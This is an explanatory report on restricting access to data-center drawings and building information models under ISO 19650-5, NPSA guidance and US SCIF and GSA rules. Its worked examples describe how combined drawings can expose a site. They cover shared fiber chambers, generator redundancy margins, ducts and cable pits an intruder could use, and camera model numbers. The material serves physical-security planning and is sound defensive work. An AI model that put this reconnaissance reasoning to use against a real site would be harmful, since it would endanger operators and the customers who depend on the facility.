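# Need-to-know control of data-center drawings and building models

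## What data-center drawings and models contain, and who receives them

Need-to-know control of data-center drawings and building models means giving each firm that designs, builds or tests a data center only the information its work requires. Dozens of firms work on a large data center, and their combined drawings show where the power, cooling, network and security equipment is and which parts depend on which others. An owner worried about sabotage, burglary or espionage therefore has a reason to divide the design. Dividing it is hard because the parts of a building have to fit together. A pipefitter who does not know where the cable trays run, for example, may hang a pipe through one.

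*Planning and Design Considerations for On-Premises Computing Environments* (Hughes, Sweeney and Kasunic, 2021) defines a data center as a facility that hosts computer systems and their storage and telecommunications equipment. The computers also need battery banks that bridge a power cut (an uninterruptible power supply, or UPS), generators that take over from the batteries, air conditioning, badge locks and cameras. *Building Data Centers* (Burbury, Clere and colleagues, 2025) reports that many sites now need more than 100 megawatts of power and that some reach a gigawatt. It puts the cost of the largest AI projects at five to ten billion dollars or more.

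### From concept to handover

When a company wants a new data center with two computer halls on an open site, its first documents contain no drawings. According to Hughes and colleagues, who write about small and mid-sized data centers, the users' needs determine the software, and the software determines how much computing, storage and network capacity the building must hold. Only then can engineers size the power supply and the cooling. The resulting brief may be a few pages of figures, but the power demand alone gives a fair idea of how much computing the owner plans to install.

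Once the owner has chosen the land, the designers draw a site plan. It shows the fence, gates, roads, buildings, substation and generator yard, and where cables and water pipes cross the boundary.

The design then moves through fixed phases. The University of Minnesota (2024) sorts the documents it requires under predesign, schematic design, design development and construction documents, the usual American sequence. British architects use the numbered stages of the Royal Institute of British Architects (RIBA), where concept design is stage 2, handover is stage 6 and the building's use is stage 7.

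During schematic design, the architect settles the floor plans, including walls, doors and room names. The electrical engineer draws the first one-line (or single-line) diagram, which represents each multi-wire circuit as one line and shows the path of power from the grid connection through transformers, switchgear and batteries to the computers. The diagram is not to scale and shows which equipment depends on which for power, rather than where the equipment is located.

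Designers draw single-line diagrams early. Duke University expects them for all building systems by the end of schematic design, when it considers the overall design half complete. The US Bureau of Indian Affairs puts the same phase at 20 percent in its school design handbook, BIA (2007). A reader of the schematic set can therefore learn how the building works long before the details are settled.

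Design development adds sizes and positions. In *Electrical systems from design to commissioning*, a worked example on the equipment maker Caterpillar's site, a one-line diagram begins as a few blocks and gains detail with each phase. The mechanical engineer draws cooling schematics, which trace water or air from the chillers to the halls and back, and then mechanical plans. These plans include duct layouts and dimensions, equipment and damper locations, and any supplemental cooling, according to FMLink's *Types of Drawings in a Typical Set of Construction Documents*. Plumbing plans add pipe sizes, isolation valves and tanks. *Data Center Design*, a guide from the software vendor Mastt, advises owners to map cameras, access control, perimeter security and mantraps (pairs of interlocking doors that admit one person at a time) during design development too.

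The construction documents are the set that contractors use to price and build. An older standard from GSA, the agency that manages US federal office buildings, for example, calls for them to include floor plans of the power distribution, a single-line diagram covering normal, emergency and UPS power, separate single-line diagrams of the fire alarm and telecommunications systems, and details of the underfloor distribution. The set also contains cable routes, written specifications and equipment schedules. A schedule is a table with one row per item, usually giving its tag number, rating and location.

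The owner or its contractor issues this material to firms in separate design packages, each holding the drawings, specifications, schedules and model files for one part of the work. This is often done for speed, because construction can begin on one part while engineers are still designing another. The foundation crew on the two-hall site, for example, may be pouring concrete before the electrical design of the halls is final. Need-to-know control can build on this division, which the industry already makes for commercial reasons, but packages drawn up for speed may not separate information the way security would require.

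During construction, the trades and equipment makers add shop drawings, which give the exact dimensions of what they will install. Testing follows, which Mastt describes as a sequence of factory tests, on-site installation checks, tests of the systems working together, and acceptance by the operator. At handover, the operator receives the as-built model, a record of what the trades actually installed and where. OpenSpace, a vendor of site-documentation software, notes that once a wall or ceiling is closed, this record is the only evidence of what lies behind it. The as-built model is therefore the most useful document for both maintenance engineers and intruders.

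Burbury and colleagues advise owners who build several data centers to keep a proven design as uniform as possible across projects. When owners do this, a layout leaked from one project may also describe their other data centers.

### How a building information model differs from a drawing

A drawing consists of lines and text that a trained person interprets. A building information model (BIM) is a three-dimensional digital model whose objects carry data such as manufacturer, rating, location and connections. A cooling pump appears on a plan as a circle with a tag beside it, while in the model a user can select the pump to read its capacity and see which pipes connect to it.

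Information is easier to find in a model than in a set of drawings. Someone with the model of the two-hall site could search for every camera, count the generators and add up their ratings, or trace the power supply of one rack of computers back to the transformer. An engineer with the complete paper set could find the same answers by comparing one-line diagrams, floor plans and schedules, but the work would take time and skill. Piazzi, in *Why do we need ISO 19650-5?*, contrasts a keyword search with a hunt through a stack of hundreds of drawings, and calls BIM "one of the best hostile reconnaissance tools ever created". That is a specialist's opinion and not an experimental finding, but it is clear how a searchable model could help an attacker. However, a user can trace only the connections that somebody modeled, and early models often contain generic blocks in place of real equipment.

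Several firms contribute to the whole model. Make UK's *An introduction to building information modelling* (2018) explains that each discipline creates its own model and the project team then merges them into a combined view, the federated model. The team usually stores and issues the files through a common data environment, a shared system that is now most often a cloud service.

### The firms and their work

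RIBA groups the participants into a client team, a design team and a construction team, with officials and advisers outside all three. The table lists the usual recipients on a data-center project and the information each mainly uses.

| Recipient | What it does | What it mainly works from |
|---|---|---|
| Owner | Sets requirements, pays, approves the design | The whole design, though few of its staff need all of it |
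| Architect | Arranges rooms, walls and doors; often leads the design team | Floor plans and the space that each system needs |
| Structural engineer | Designs foundations and frame | Weights and positions of heavy equipment |
| Electrical engineer | Designs the supply from the grid to the racks | One-line diagrams, load lists, equipment schedules |
| Mechanical engineer | Designs cooling, ventilation and piping | Heat loads, cooling schematics, duct and pipe plans |
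| Network designer | Designs cabling and outside connections | Rack layouts, cable routes, carriers' entry points |
| Security designer | Designs cameras, door controls, alarms and barriers | Floor plans, site plan, the owner's risk assessment |
| General contractor | Runs construction and hires the trades | In ordinary practice, every package |
| Trades | Install one system each | Their own package and whatever lies in its path |
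| Equipment makers | Build generators, chillers, switchgear and the like | Ratings, dimensions and connection points |
| Commissioning firm | Tests systems separately and together | Diagrams and control sequences of every system under test |
| Code officials | Check the design against building and fire codes | Exits, structure, fire protection, electrical safety |
| Operator | Runs and maintains the building | As-built model, schedules and manuals |

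Others may join the list. University of Minnesota's property insurer, for instance, receives documents from schematic design onward.

One firm often fills several rows of the table. Burbury and colleagues say that owners usually want a single contractor to answer for both design and construction, and that most large data centers to date have used such a design-build contract. That contractor holds much of the material listed in the table, though how much depends on its scope of work. Some contractors build only a shell with ventilation and cooling, where the owner installs its own computers, while others deliver a complete working facility, computers included. An experienced technology company may also keep closer control of the design, partly for information security.

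Files can also leak from any recipient. NPSA's *New NCSC Cyber Security for Construction Businesses guidance* warns that attackers target construction firms of all sizes for the sensitive data they hold and the large payments they handle. NPSA is the National Protective Security Authority, the British government's adviser on physical and personnel security.

### Need-to-know, compartments and aggregation

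The phrase "need-to-know" comes from the handling of state secrets. One of the official US definitions in NIST's *need-to-know* describes a decision by an authorized holder of information that a prospective recipient requires specific information to carry out official duties. In construction, too, the holder of the information decides, rather than the person requesting it, and each decision covers particular information for a particular task. Neither rank nor trustworthiness is enough to justify access. ClearanceJobs, a recruitment site for people with security clearances, similarly explains that a clearance makes someone eligible to see secrets but does not entitle them to see all of them. NPSA's *Data centre physical perimeter and building risks for owners* (2023) applies the rule to new data centers, advising owners to share sensitive design information only with those who need it.

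A compartment is a set of information with its own list of approved readers. US intelligence agencies use the term for material that people with a security clearance still need separate approval to see. On a building project, the camera and alarm layouts could form one compartment. A structural engineer would not be on its list, even if the owner trusted them completely, because the engineer doesn't need those layouts to design the structure.

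Aggregation means combining items that are harmless alone into something sensitive. The UK government's *Guidance 1.5* (2023), written for its security staff, distinguishes aggregation by accumulation, where the volume of items creates the value, from aggregation by association, where a link between items creates it.

Suppose two telephone companies each run a fiber-optic cable to the two-hall site, so that if one is cut, the other still works. Each company's drawing shows only its own cable. Neither drawing alone shows that both cables pass through the same underground chamber near the gate, but a contractor who overlays them can see that the site could lose both connections at that single point.

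Under the British guidance, combining data does not usually change the classification of the separate items, but the combined set may need a higher one. An owner who reviews documents one at a time and correctly finds each harmless can therefore still give one firm a dangerous set. The general contractor and the commissioning firm are the most likely to end up with such a set, because their jobs are largely about making the parts work together.

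### What an outsider gains from a full layout

Sabotage is the most direct use of these drawings. Data centers have spare equipment so that one failure does not stop the computers, and the one-line diagram shows how much spare capacity there is and where the main and backup supplies share a component. Attackers have shown interest in such targets. The law firm WilmerHale's briefing *Data Center Security* (2026) reports that drone strikes in March 2026 hit two Amazon Web Services facilities in the United Arab Emirates, and that a strike near a third facility, in Bahrain, damaged it. An attacker with drones can aim at a whole building without a floor plan, but detailed plans matter more to an attacker with fewer resources, who has to choose a single thing to damage.

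An attack can begin with the building management system, which controls ventilation, cooling and often power. NPSA warns that disrupting this system could cause an outage. WilmerHale describes an October 2026 attack on refrigeration controllers at hundreds of French supermarkets, which raised temperatures until the affected stores had to throw out stock. A layout that identifies a data center's controllers and their network would help an attacker find a similar weakness faster.

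Duct plans, cable routes and camera layouts are the documents useful to an intruder. NPSA asks owners to put grilles over any duct large enough for a person, and mesh over smaller ones that someone could use to pass material out of a secure area. It also singles out cable pits, whose covers owners often overlook, and meet-me rooms, where outside networks connect to those in the building. An ordinary thief could use an equipment schedule with room numbers to learn which rooms to enter. *Thieves Are Making a Fortune Heisting AI Data Center Equipment* (Wilkins, 2026) reports an expert estimate that thieves had taken more than $100 million worth of AI data-center components since June 2026.

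A spy trying to stay unnoticed would search a data center's plans for ceiling voids, raised floors and walls shared with less guarded rooms. Shah and Feldman (2026) argue in *The Global Data Center Boom Is a Gift to Spies* that someone with regular access to a shared data center could plant a surveillance device near another tenant's servers or swap in altered parts. Construction gives spies more opportunities because workers pass through unfinished rooms and the walls are still open.

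The reason to keep a data center's layout secret is to make reconnaissance harder. NPSA reasons that attackers who may get only one chance plan carefully, and that those who cannot get the information from documents must either abandon the plan or visit the site and risk detection. A layout alone does not get anyone past a guard, however, and some of it is already public. Aerial photographs show generators and cooling plant, and planning applications can disclose more, which is why NPSA urges early talks with planning officials.

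### Sites that hold AI model weights

The stakes are higher when a data center holds the weights of an advanced AI model, the numbers that training produces and that determine what the model can do. RAND, an American research institute, warned in 2024 that anyone who steals the weights has an AI developer's "crown jewels" and can misuse them almost without restraint. A thief gets the results of training without paying for the data, research and computing behind them. There are also many copies of the weights. FAI's *Data center security standards for AI* notes that a checkpoint, which operators save so that a long training run can recover from a failure, is a portable copy of the model.

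A target this valuable attracts more capable attackers. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a draft standard for the best-protected AI sites, is designed for a state-backed attacker with the equivalent of 1,000 experts, years to spend and a budget of up to $1 billion. Such an attacker could collect drawings from many small firms and piece them together, which a burglar would be unlikely to attempt.

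The draft also makes the building part of the protection. It calls for an unbroken enclosure of walls, floor and ceiling around every system with network access to the weights, with shielding against stray radio signals from which an eavesdropper might recover data. Pipes, ducts and power cables must pass through the enclosure without weakening it. Construction drawings of such a site would show where the enclosure runs and every point where something passes through it. The draft confines each weight enclave, the isolated group of systems that work directly on the weights, to a single facility, so a plan that labels the enclave's room would show an attacker which room to target.

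Thiergart and colleagues want AI companies to be able to reach this level by 2028 or 2029. They begin with construction and hardware because owners cannot add these at short notice. Designers and bidders may therefore handle the drawings years before any weights arrive, and possibly before the owner has decided how secret the building needs to be.

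## Deciding which parts of a design are sensitive

Before an owner can divide a design, someone has to decide which parts of it need protection. The international standard for this decision is ISO 19650-5:2020 (ISO, 2020), written mainly for buildings and infrastructure designed with BIM. Under the standard, information is sensitive if its loss, misuse or alteration, or access by the wrong person, could endanger people, compromise trade secrets, cause commercial or economic harm, or threaten a country's security.

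An owner may already follow ISO/IEC 27001, the general standard for information security. But it sets requirements for a single organization, and ISO considers it unsuitable for a group of independent firms that share a building model.

### Origins and use of the standard

The method began in Britain with the British Standards Institution's (BSI) *PAS 1192-5:2015* (2015). A PAS, or publicly available specification, is a code of practice that BSI can produce quickly and later turn into a full standard. NPSA's predecessor sponsored this one, and the specification's steering group included the Atomic Weapons Establishment, the Metropolitan Police and several large engineering firms. It covers details of sensitive equipment that outsiders cannot otherwise see, and some details of equipment they can easily locate. It also covers data that becomes sensitive when aggregated or when it records the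 position of equipment more accurately.

ISO published its version in June 2020 and widened the scope from built assets to any project, product or service that involves sensitive information. It clearly drew on the British text, since the document is still called "this PAS" in a catalog entry for the draft from the Slovenian standards body SIST (2020). The British edition, BSI's *Security-minded approach to information management*, replaced the 2015 specification and is identical to the ISO text. CEN adopted the standard in Europe as *EN ISO 19650-5:2020* (2020), and Standards Australia adopted it as *AS ISO 19650.5:2021* (2021). ISO confirmed the standard in a 2025 review, so the 2020 edition remains current.

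These adoptions don't show how many projects carry out the process, and there seems to be no published count. The best evidence of use comes from the British government. NPSA's *Build it Secure* recommends the standard for new buildings, and the trade magazine Construction Management reports that the infrastructure authority's roadmap to 2030 makes the opening assessment mandatory. The change has been uneven even in Britain, where ProtectUK, a police guidance site, has continued to refer readers to the 2015 specification.

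### From triage to contract

ISO's flow chart has 15 numbered steps, and Construction Management counts more than 100 possible actions. The table groups them by the record each part of the process produces.

| Step | What goes in | What comes out |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity assessment and triage | Project description, possible security risks, neighbors' concerns | A signed decision on whether the remaining steps apply |
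| Governance | The triage decision | Named people who answer for security |
| Security strategy | Sensitive items, threats and weaknesses | A risk assessment, chosen measures and a list of accepted risks |
| Security management plan | The chosen measures | Policies, information requirements, and rules for outsiders, deliveries and audits |
| Incident plan | The policies and the accepted risks | Instructions for finding, containing and reviewing a breach |
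| Appointments | The information requirements | Contract terms and information-sharing agreements |

The organization that starts the project also begins the assessment, which ISO assigns to that organization's top management. If several organizations are involved, their managers have to coordinate. The managers consider what could go wrong when more people can obtain the information, then decide whether all or part of the project is sensitive.

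NPSA's form for this step, *Application of the Security Triage Process*, lists the kinds of building that count as sensitive, including critical national infrastructure, sites with a defense or diplomatic function, commercial sites that hold valuable materials, landmarks, and crowded places. The form also has a table for neighboring buildings. For example, if surveyors at the two-hall site will record part of the substation next door, the data-center owner should ask the substation's owner how to handle that data.

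The form allows four outcomes, ST1 to ST4. After ST4, the owner only has to decide whether a security-minded approach would still bring realistic business benefits. The owner can file the form and stop if it would not, if the building is not sensitive, and if the neighbors have made no requests. The owner must still protect commercial and personal information, and must review the decision if a change to the project could affect its sensitivity.

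If a project is sensitive, the owner next prepares a security strategy. NPSA's template, *Built Asset Security Strategy*, begins with a list of possible attackers, their motives and the period in which each might act, from planning and tendering through to disposal. The owner then lists what each attacker might do and the weaknesses that would help. The only action already filled in is "hostile reconnaissance", the study of a target before an attack. The owner rates each risk by likelihood and severity, proposes measures, and rates the risk again with the measures in place. The template also has a column for the owner's reasons for rejecting a measure.

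The security management plan turns the chosen measures into working rules. Piazzi, in *Understanding ISO 19650-5*, suggests that it should settle which details the wider team may see, who needs the restricted ones and for how long, what those people should do with them afterwards, and how the owner will respond to a leak. The leak response belongs in the separate incident plan. McPartland (2015), in *Implementing a security-minded BIM approach*, says that a near miss also led to a review under the older British specification. ISO accepts that nobody can realistically recover every copy of information once it is public, so a leak can be contained only to a limited extent.

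None of this binds an architect or a cable installer until it appears in an agreement with that firm. But bidders need enough information to price the work before any contract exists. At this stage, the owner can use an information-sharing agreement and keep sensitive material separate from the general bid documents. NPSA's *SCA for Planning, Design, Manufacture and Construction of New Assets* (2022) adds a check by outside specialists, who review the security requirements before the owner issues the bid documents and then assess whether each bidder could meet them.

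When the owner appoints a firm, the security requirements become contract terms. A standard definition of a security management plan from May 2020, quoted in Designing Buildings Wiki's *Security management plan*, includes any policies, protocols and procedures that the plan refers to, so the owner doesn't have to copy them into the contract. Piazzi asks whether the duties also apply to subcontractors. On a data center they must, because the general contractor passes drawings to trades that have no contract with the owner. ISO also has provisions for the period after the contract is awarded and for the end of the appointment, when the firm no longer needs the files but probably still has them.

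### What to withhold at each stage

The standard describes a process and leaves the choice of drawings largely to the owner. NPSA's *Building Information Model (BIM) Plain Language Questions* (2015) is more concrete, listing questions for the owner to answer at each project stage, with the stages numbered as in the RIBA system. The questions refer to PAS 1192-5, but they also fit the newer standard.

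At stage 1, while the owner is writing the brief, NPSA asks them to consider what to leave out of exchanges with planning authorities and other outside bodies. It expects the owner to redact documents where appropriate and to agree special handling with the planning authority. NPSA's *The planning process* describes a procedure in British law for handling sensitive information in planning applications. The procedure covers embassies and critical national infrastructure, and allows for "closed evidence". NPSA also advises owners to remove or simplify sensitive details in public consultations and promotional articles.

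Planning officials have to know the procedure exists. The Department for Communities and Local Government's *Sensitive Information in Planning Applications* (2012) told every chief planning officer in England that the government's 2007 instructions still applied, because some authorities were unsure. An owner who waits until the application is ready may have to deal with an official who has never used the procedure when the drawings are about to go online.

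Another question at stage 1 is whether to split up the COBie files. COBie (Construction Operations Building Information Exchange) is a format for passing structured lists of rooms and equipment to the people who will run a building. NPSA expects information about sensitive equipment to go in separate files where appropriate. Owners benefit from deciding this early, because if every firm has entered its equipment in one list for two years, someone will have to find and remove the sensitive rows, and older copies will still contain them.

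By stage 3 the rooms have names, and NPSA puts the names and functions of areas under strict need-to-know control, together with the building's use and any sensitive performance requirements. On the two-hall site, the general floor plans might show "Room 114" where the owner's copy shows the security control room. Even with a neutral name, a room with unusual doors, cooling and cable connections may still be easy to recognize.

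Designers also need to provide for equipment that they aren't allowed to see. NPSA would have specialist subcontractors give them the relevant facts. For example, the firm that designs the alarm system could tell the electrical engineer that a cabinet in Room 114 needs two kilowatts from a battery-backed circuit, without identifying the equipment inside.

At stage 4, technical design, the controls extend to each sensitive item's name, manufacturer, model number, performance and connections. A camera symbol shows an intruder where to expect a camera. With the model number, the intruder can look up the camera's field of view and search for known software flaws, and may be able to follow its connections to the recorder. For the most sensitive buildings, NPSA extends need-to-know to evacuation procedures, contingency measures and maintenance information when these are shared outside the owner's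 organization and its embedded partners.

During construction, workers can see details withheld from the drawings. NPSA therefore asks owners to install sensitive equipment when only a few specialist contractors have access to the area. This works for cameras, door controllers and network equipment, but less well for generators and switchgear, because they are large and the commissioning firm needs power to test everything else. NPSA allows for such cases and expects other security measures instead.

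At handover (stage 6), the owner has to arrange for project information to be returned, securely stored or destroyed. Return worked better with paper drawings because the owner could count the sets that came back. A firm can delete its project folder in good faith and still have drawings in email attachments, in backups and on a subcontractor's laptop. Restricting what the firm receives is more dependable than asking for it back.

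### A data center under the triage

Data centers fit some criteria on the triage form better than others. One that a government counts as critical national infrastructure is sensitive on that basis alone. A private site that trains AI models may have no defense function and no public visitors, and its computers and model weights are not obviously the "valuable materials" that the form groups with currency, chemicals and pharmaceuticals. But the form also includes a broader question about whether someone could use an asset, product or service to seriously compromise another one or its ability to function. An owner who considers the customers that depend on the site should often be able to answer yes.

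The next decision is which parts of the site are sensitive. Piazzi uses a data center as an example because the locations of its optical cables and power connections are vital to its operation, and an interruption could have serious consequences. During the project, different teams record equipment in different places and formats. The owner would like to combine these records into one list of every item that needs maintenance, with its type and location. The list would speed up repairs and help in an emergency, but Piazzi warns that it would also gather strategic information in one place, which someone could use for anything from causing a nuisance to large-scale terrorism.

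This can happen even when no team produces a secret. Suppose the two-hall site has six generators of three megawatts each. Anyone with an aerial photograph can count them because they stand in the open, and the maker's brochure gives their rating. The cooling contractor has a load list showing that the site needs 15 megawatts to keep running. An assessor who looks only at the load list might reasonably call it harmless.

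Together, the two facts show how much damage the site can absorb. Five generators supply the 15 megawatts and the sixth is spare. During a grid failure the site can lose one generator, but if it loses two, only 12 megawatts remain and some equipment has to shut down. A one-line diagram would show which two generators share a fuel line or a switchboard, and a maintenance calendar would show the week when one of them is already out of service. Piazzi similarly warns that maintenance details can show when cameras or door controls will be vulnerable.

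Precision can also make a drawing sensitive. A concept drawing may show a power cable running somewhere along the eastern boundary, which is enough for an architect but of little use to a saboteur. A later survey may locate the same cable to within a few centimeters, which is precise enough to show a saboteur where to dig.

Because of aggregation, the owner has to assess what a recipient could work out by combining a document with everything the recipient already holds and everything that is public before issuing it. The risk therefore differs between firms. The load list may be safe with a cooling contractor who has only mechanical drawings but unsafe with a commissioning firm that also has the one-line diagram.

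Which parts are sensitive also changes over time, so a triage at the start of the project is not enough. NPSA partly addresses this in its questions by asking the owner to review the security documents at every stage from concept to handover, in light of new information. That review covers the whole project, so to track what each firm has accumulated, the owner also needs a record such as an access matrix, which shows who receives each type of information.

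Assessors can also protect too much. NPSA's *Security in mind* points out that some aspects of security equipment are harmless, while a building's steel structure, which few people would consider a security feature, can be sensitive. Piazzi says that trying to secure everything on a project is a common mistake. A cooling contractor who must request permission for every duct drawing will soon look for a way around the rules, and the owner's staff will have less time to protect the one-line diagram.

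### How much protection is proportionate

ISO defines a security-minded approach as one that applies "appropriate and proportionate" measures, and BSI and NPSA use the same words. None of them explains how to measure what is proportionate. NPSA's strategy template has columns for likelihood, severity and the resulting risk, but no scale for any of them and no level above which the owner must act. Professional Security noted in its review of the 2015 specification that the document avoids specifics and devotes only a page to developing the security strategy.

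A one-point difference between assessors can decide who receives a drawing. Suppose two assessors are deciding whether the two-hall site's general contractor should receive the full one-line diagram. They score likelihood and severity from 1 to 5, multiply the scores, and restrict anything at 10 or above. Both give a leak a severity of 4. One thinks an attack is unlikely and scores its likelihood 2, for a result of 8, so the contractor gets the diagram. The other scores it 3, for a result of 12, so the contractor does not. Attacks on data centers that began with a leaked drawing are too rare, or too rarely reported, to show who is right. The threshold of 10 was also the owner's choice.

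There is a good case for not setting a universal rule on which parts of a design are sensitive. Piazzi compares a publicly visible camera system at a rural police station with a similar one at a museum that holds art worth millions of pounds. A universal rule for camera drawings would be too strict for the police station or too lax for the museum. ISO also wants small and medium-sized firms to be able to take part, and heavy fixed requirements could exclude them. NPSA's *Data Centre Security* likewise tells owners that no single approach suits every site and that they should rely on their own risk assessments.

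The flexibility of ISO 19650-5 is less useful to an owner who wants specific instructions. Two owners can follow the standard in full and reach opposite decisions about the same drawing, and an auditor could confirm only that each had carried out the steps and recorded the reasons. When NPSA's predecessor and the National Cyber Security Centre released guidance on securing data centers, DatacenterDynamics' *UK's NCSC and CPNI offer data center security guidance* predicted that experienced operators would find it high-level and of little use, and the same criticism applies to ISO 19650-5.

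The owner's incentives make this worse. According to Piazzi, the standard recommends weighing a measure's cost, how far it reduces the risk, its predicted impact and its business benefits. The owner pays for redaction and delay, while customers, neighbors or the public may bear much of the loss from an attack. Even an honest owner will choose less protection than those people would want if it weighs only its own costs and benefits.

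Independent review is a partial remedy. In NPSA's assessment program, specialists check the project for missing threats and inconsistent measures before the planning application, before construction, at completion and 12 months later, with regular reviews after that. They too must judge what is "appropriate and proportionate", so they provide a second opinion but no firmer standard. The owner can make both opinions more useful by writing down the scales and the threshold before anyone scores a drawing, which at least prevents people from quietly lowering the standard when the project is running late.

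Need-to-know is a more practical test for individual drawings, because engineers can usually check whether a firm's work requires the information. A pipefitter needs the position and size of a cable tray to avoid it, but can hang the pipe without knowing which computers the cables serve. The owner can decide this without estimating the likelihood of an attack. Proportion still matters when a firm does need dangerous information, as the commissioning firm needs the one-line diagram. The standard then leaves the owner to judge how much to spend on supervised viewing, staff checks or a divided test program.

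## How US government projects mark and handle building plans

ISO 19650-5 leaves owners to decide which drawings are sensitive. The US government has made part of that decision in advance for some of its own buildings. Its most detailed public rules cover the SCIF (sensitive compartmented information facility), a room or building accredited for work with certain intelligence information.

Two documents contain most of these rules. The US Department of Defense (DoD) document *SCIF/SAPF Planning, Design, and Construction* (2023) covers every DoD project to build, renovate or repair a sensitive compartmented information facility (SCIF) or a similar facility for a special access program (SAPF). It draws on the National Counterintelligence and Security Center's *Technical Specifications for Construction and Management of Sensitive Compartmented Information Facilities* (2020), which applies to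 all US intelligence agencies. DoD used a slightly later edition of that specification and gives any newer edition precedence over its own text.

### A security plan before the contract

Two officials control the information on a SCIF project. The site security manager is responsible for security from planning through construction, and the accrediting official decides whether the finished room may hold intelligence. The manager writes a construction security plan, which sets the project's security rules, including how people must handle its drawings. The accrediting official must approve the plan before anyone awards a construction contract.

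The timing of a security plan matters because its rules are of little use once the drawings have gone out by ordinary email. Bidders see drawings before the contract is awarded, so a plan approved just before the award would come too late to protect the bid documents. The National Counterintelligence and Security Center partly addresses this by advising managers to coordinate security plans with the accrediting official before anyone designs the construction plans, orders materials or signs contracts. This earlier coordination is only advised, although approval before the award is required. DoD also calls for a preliminary plan during the planning phase, which gives the designers something to follow.

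DoD also allows only US companies to do the design work, and they must use US citizens or "U.S. persons", a category that includes lawful permanent residents. If a company uses anyone else, the accrediting official must make sure that extra precautions are in place and recorded in the construction security plan. The site security manager must report any departure from the security plan to the official within three business days.

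### One floor plan in three versions

Suppose the Defense Department owns the two-hall site and wants a SCIF in Room 120, next to the offices. A drafter makes three versions of the ground-floor plan. All three show the same walls, doors and ducts and differ only in their wording.

Room 120 is a "Controlled Area" in the first version and a "SCIF" in the second. The third adds a note that a metal pipe through the east wall could carry signals out of the room, and that the plumber should fit a non-conductive section. The note concerns TEMPEST, the government's name for the study and control of such stray signals.

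| Version | Words on the plan | Minimum protection | Main consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unlabeled | "Controlled Area" | Whatever the construction security plan requires | May be public if the plan allows it |
| Labeled | "SCIF" | CUI | No public release, and no sending over the internet without encryption |
| Labeled with weaknesses | "SCIF", the pipe and the remedy | Confidential | The rules for classified information apply |

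Controlled unclassified information (CUI) is unclassified government information that holders must protect and share only as the rules allow. Confidential is the lowest level of US classified information. Both are minimums, and a project's classification guide may require more.

The full address and identity of a sensitive compartmented information facility (SCIF) must be protected at least as controlled unclassified information (CUI), so DoD instructs planners and designers not to identify SCIF locations on their documents. With the site security manager's approval, they can label the space "Restricted Area", "Controlled Space", "Secure Area" or another name that does not reveal its purpose.

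The third version is more sensitive because it connects a weakness to a place. If the note about the pipe identified the SCIF only by an ID number, and nobody could connect that number to the building, the note would be unclassified. The first floor plan might be unclassified too, but the two together are at least Confidential. This is the aggregation by association that the British guidance describes, but here the government has decided the classification in advance, so the drafter does not have to estimate the risk.

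The same reasoning applies to threats. The government keeps a classified list that rates the threat in different countries. According to the National Counterintelligence and Security Center, a document that links a threat rating to a SCIF's location, even just its city or country, normally has the same classification as the list. The center added a warning about this in 2012, presumably because planners could easily make this link without noticing.

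The general design of a SCIF, however, is public. The center's specification describes a standard wall with three layers of wallboard, each five-eighths of an inch thick, on metal or wooden studs with sound insulation between them. It also covers doors, locks and vents. The general design would be hard to keep secret because contractors have to price and build these features, so the government instead protects information linking the design to a particular building.

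A neutral label offers limited protection because DoD's list of suggested names is public, so "Controlled Area" on a military floor plan is already a hint. Someone who also has the wall sections and door schedule could compare them with the published specification and probably recognize the room. The label works best against a person who has only the floor plan or who searches thousands of files for the word "SCIF", and is much less effective against the general contractor.

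Encryption also offers only limited protection. DoD bans sending or posting an identified SCIF plan on unprotected systems, and calls for "some type of encryption" on the internet. Encryption stops someone from reading the file on its way to a subcontractor. After the subcontractor opens it, the file's safety depends on that firm's computers and staff, and on whether the construction security plan covers them.

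### Alarm drawings and the complete file

A separate rule covers alarm drawings, which show where the sensors are and how their cables reach the control unit. An intruder could use the drawings to look for a gap in coverage or a cable to cut. The accrediting official decides who may receive the technical drawings, installation instructions and specifications, and the construction security plan records the decision. The National Counterintelligence and Security Center changed this rule in 2015 to restrict distribution.

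The rule gives the decision to a named official but includes no standard list of recipients. On the example site, the official might let the alarm installer see the full sensor layout and give the carpenter only the size and position of the hole for the door switch. Another official could decide to share more.

Alarm installers face tighter personnel rules than most other trades. Inside the United States, general construction is open to US persons, but only US citizens working for US companies may install and test the alarm. If the alarm protects classified information, DoD also requires them to pass a trustworthiness check first.

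Someone still has to see how everything fits together. Before the accrediting official can approve the room, the project team has to assemble much of the design in one file:

- the site plan, floor plans and ceiling plans
- wall sections and door details
- one-line diagrams for power, telecommunications and security systems
- details of every pipe, duct and cable that passes through the perimeter
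- the as-built drawings

The site security manager or other approved staff may also photograph the walls before workers close them. The photographs help inspectors check insulation and shielding but, like an as-built model, would also help an intruder.

This file is for the site security manager, so the government has at least identified who should hold the full set. DoD's other rules on drawings cover labels, encryption and classification. Whether the plumber receives the electrical drawings, or the general contractor receives everything, is left to the construction security plan.

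### Ordinary federal buildings

Most of the drawings that federal contractors handle are unrelated to intelligence work. GSA has controlled some information about federal buildings since the 1995 bombing of the Alfred P. Murrah Federal Building in Oklahoma City. Its inspector general's office, GSA OIG, explains that an early policy was meant to make building documents less available to people who wanted to cause harm, without withholding them from designers, contractors, schools and local governments with a legitimate need.

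GSA's current order, *Security for Sensitive Building Information Related to Federal Buildings, Grounds, or Property* (PBS 3490.3, 2021), runs until March 2028. It places sensitive building information in the Physical Security category of controlled unclassified information (CUI). Holders have to control only the information that qualifies as CUI and is marked as CUI, and GSA does not treat every drawing of a federal building as CUI.

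The order applies to "all holders" of this information, so a bidder who receives a marked drawing and a contractor who builds from it must both protect it as the order and the federal CUI regulation (32 CFR part 2002) require. GSA's *Controlled Unclassified Information (CUI) Policy* covers anyone who handles the agency's CUI under an agreement with CUI provisions, which can be a contract or an information-sharing agreement. GSA can therefore use an information-sharing agreement to bind a bidder that has no construction contract.

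The duty depends on the marking, so if an employee forgets to mark a sensitive floor plan, the contractor may have no way of knowing that it needs protection. Many old drawings carry an earlier label, "Sensitive But Unclassified", and people must now handle them as CUI. GSA can leave the old label on a drawing inside the agency, but must mark or identify the drawing as CUI before giving it to an outside architect.

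GSA and DoD also differ on what is sensitive. GSA's order does not cover building occupancy data, whereas with a SCIF, DoD wants first to hide what the room is used for. An owner who copied only the GSA order could protect the camera drawings and still hand out a plan showing which tenant is on each floor.

Marking a drawing does not secure the computer that stores it. In 2008, GSA's Office of Inspector General warned senior managers about the online systems project teams were using to share building information, many of which appeared to be outside the control of the agency's information officers. It concluded that GSA needed better controls to reduce the risk of a harmful disclosure.

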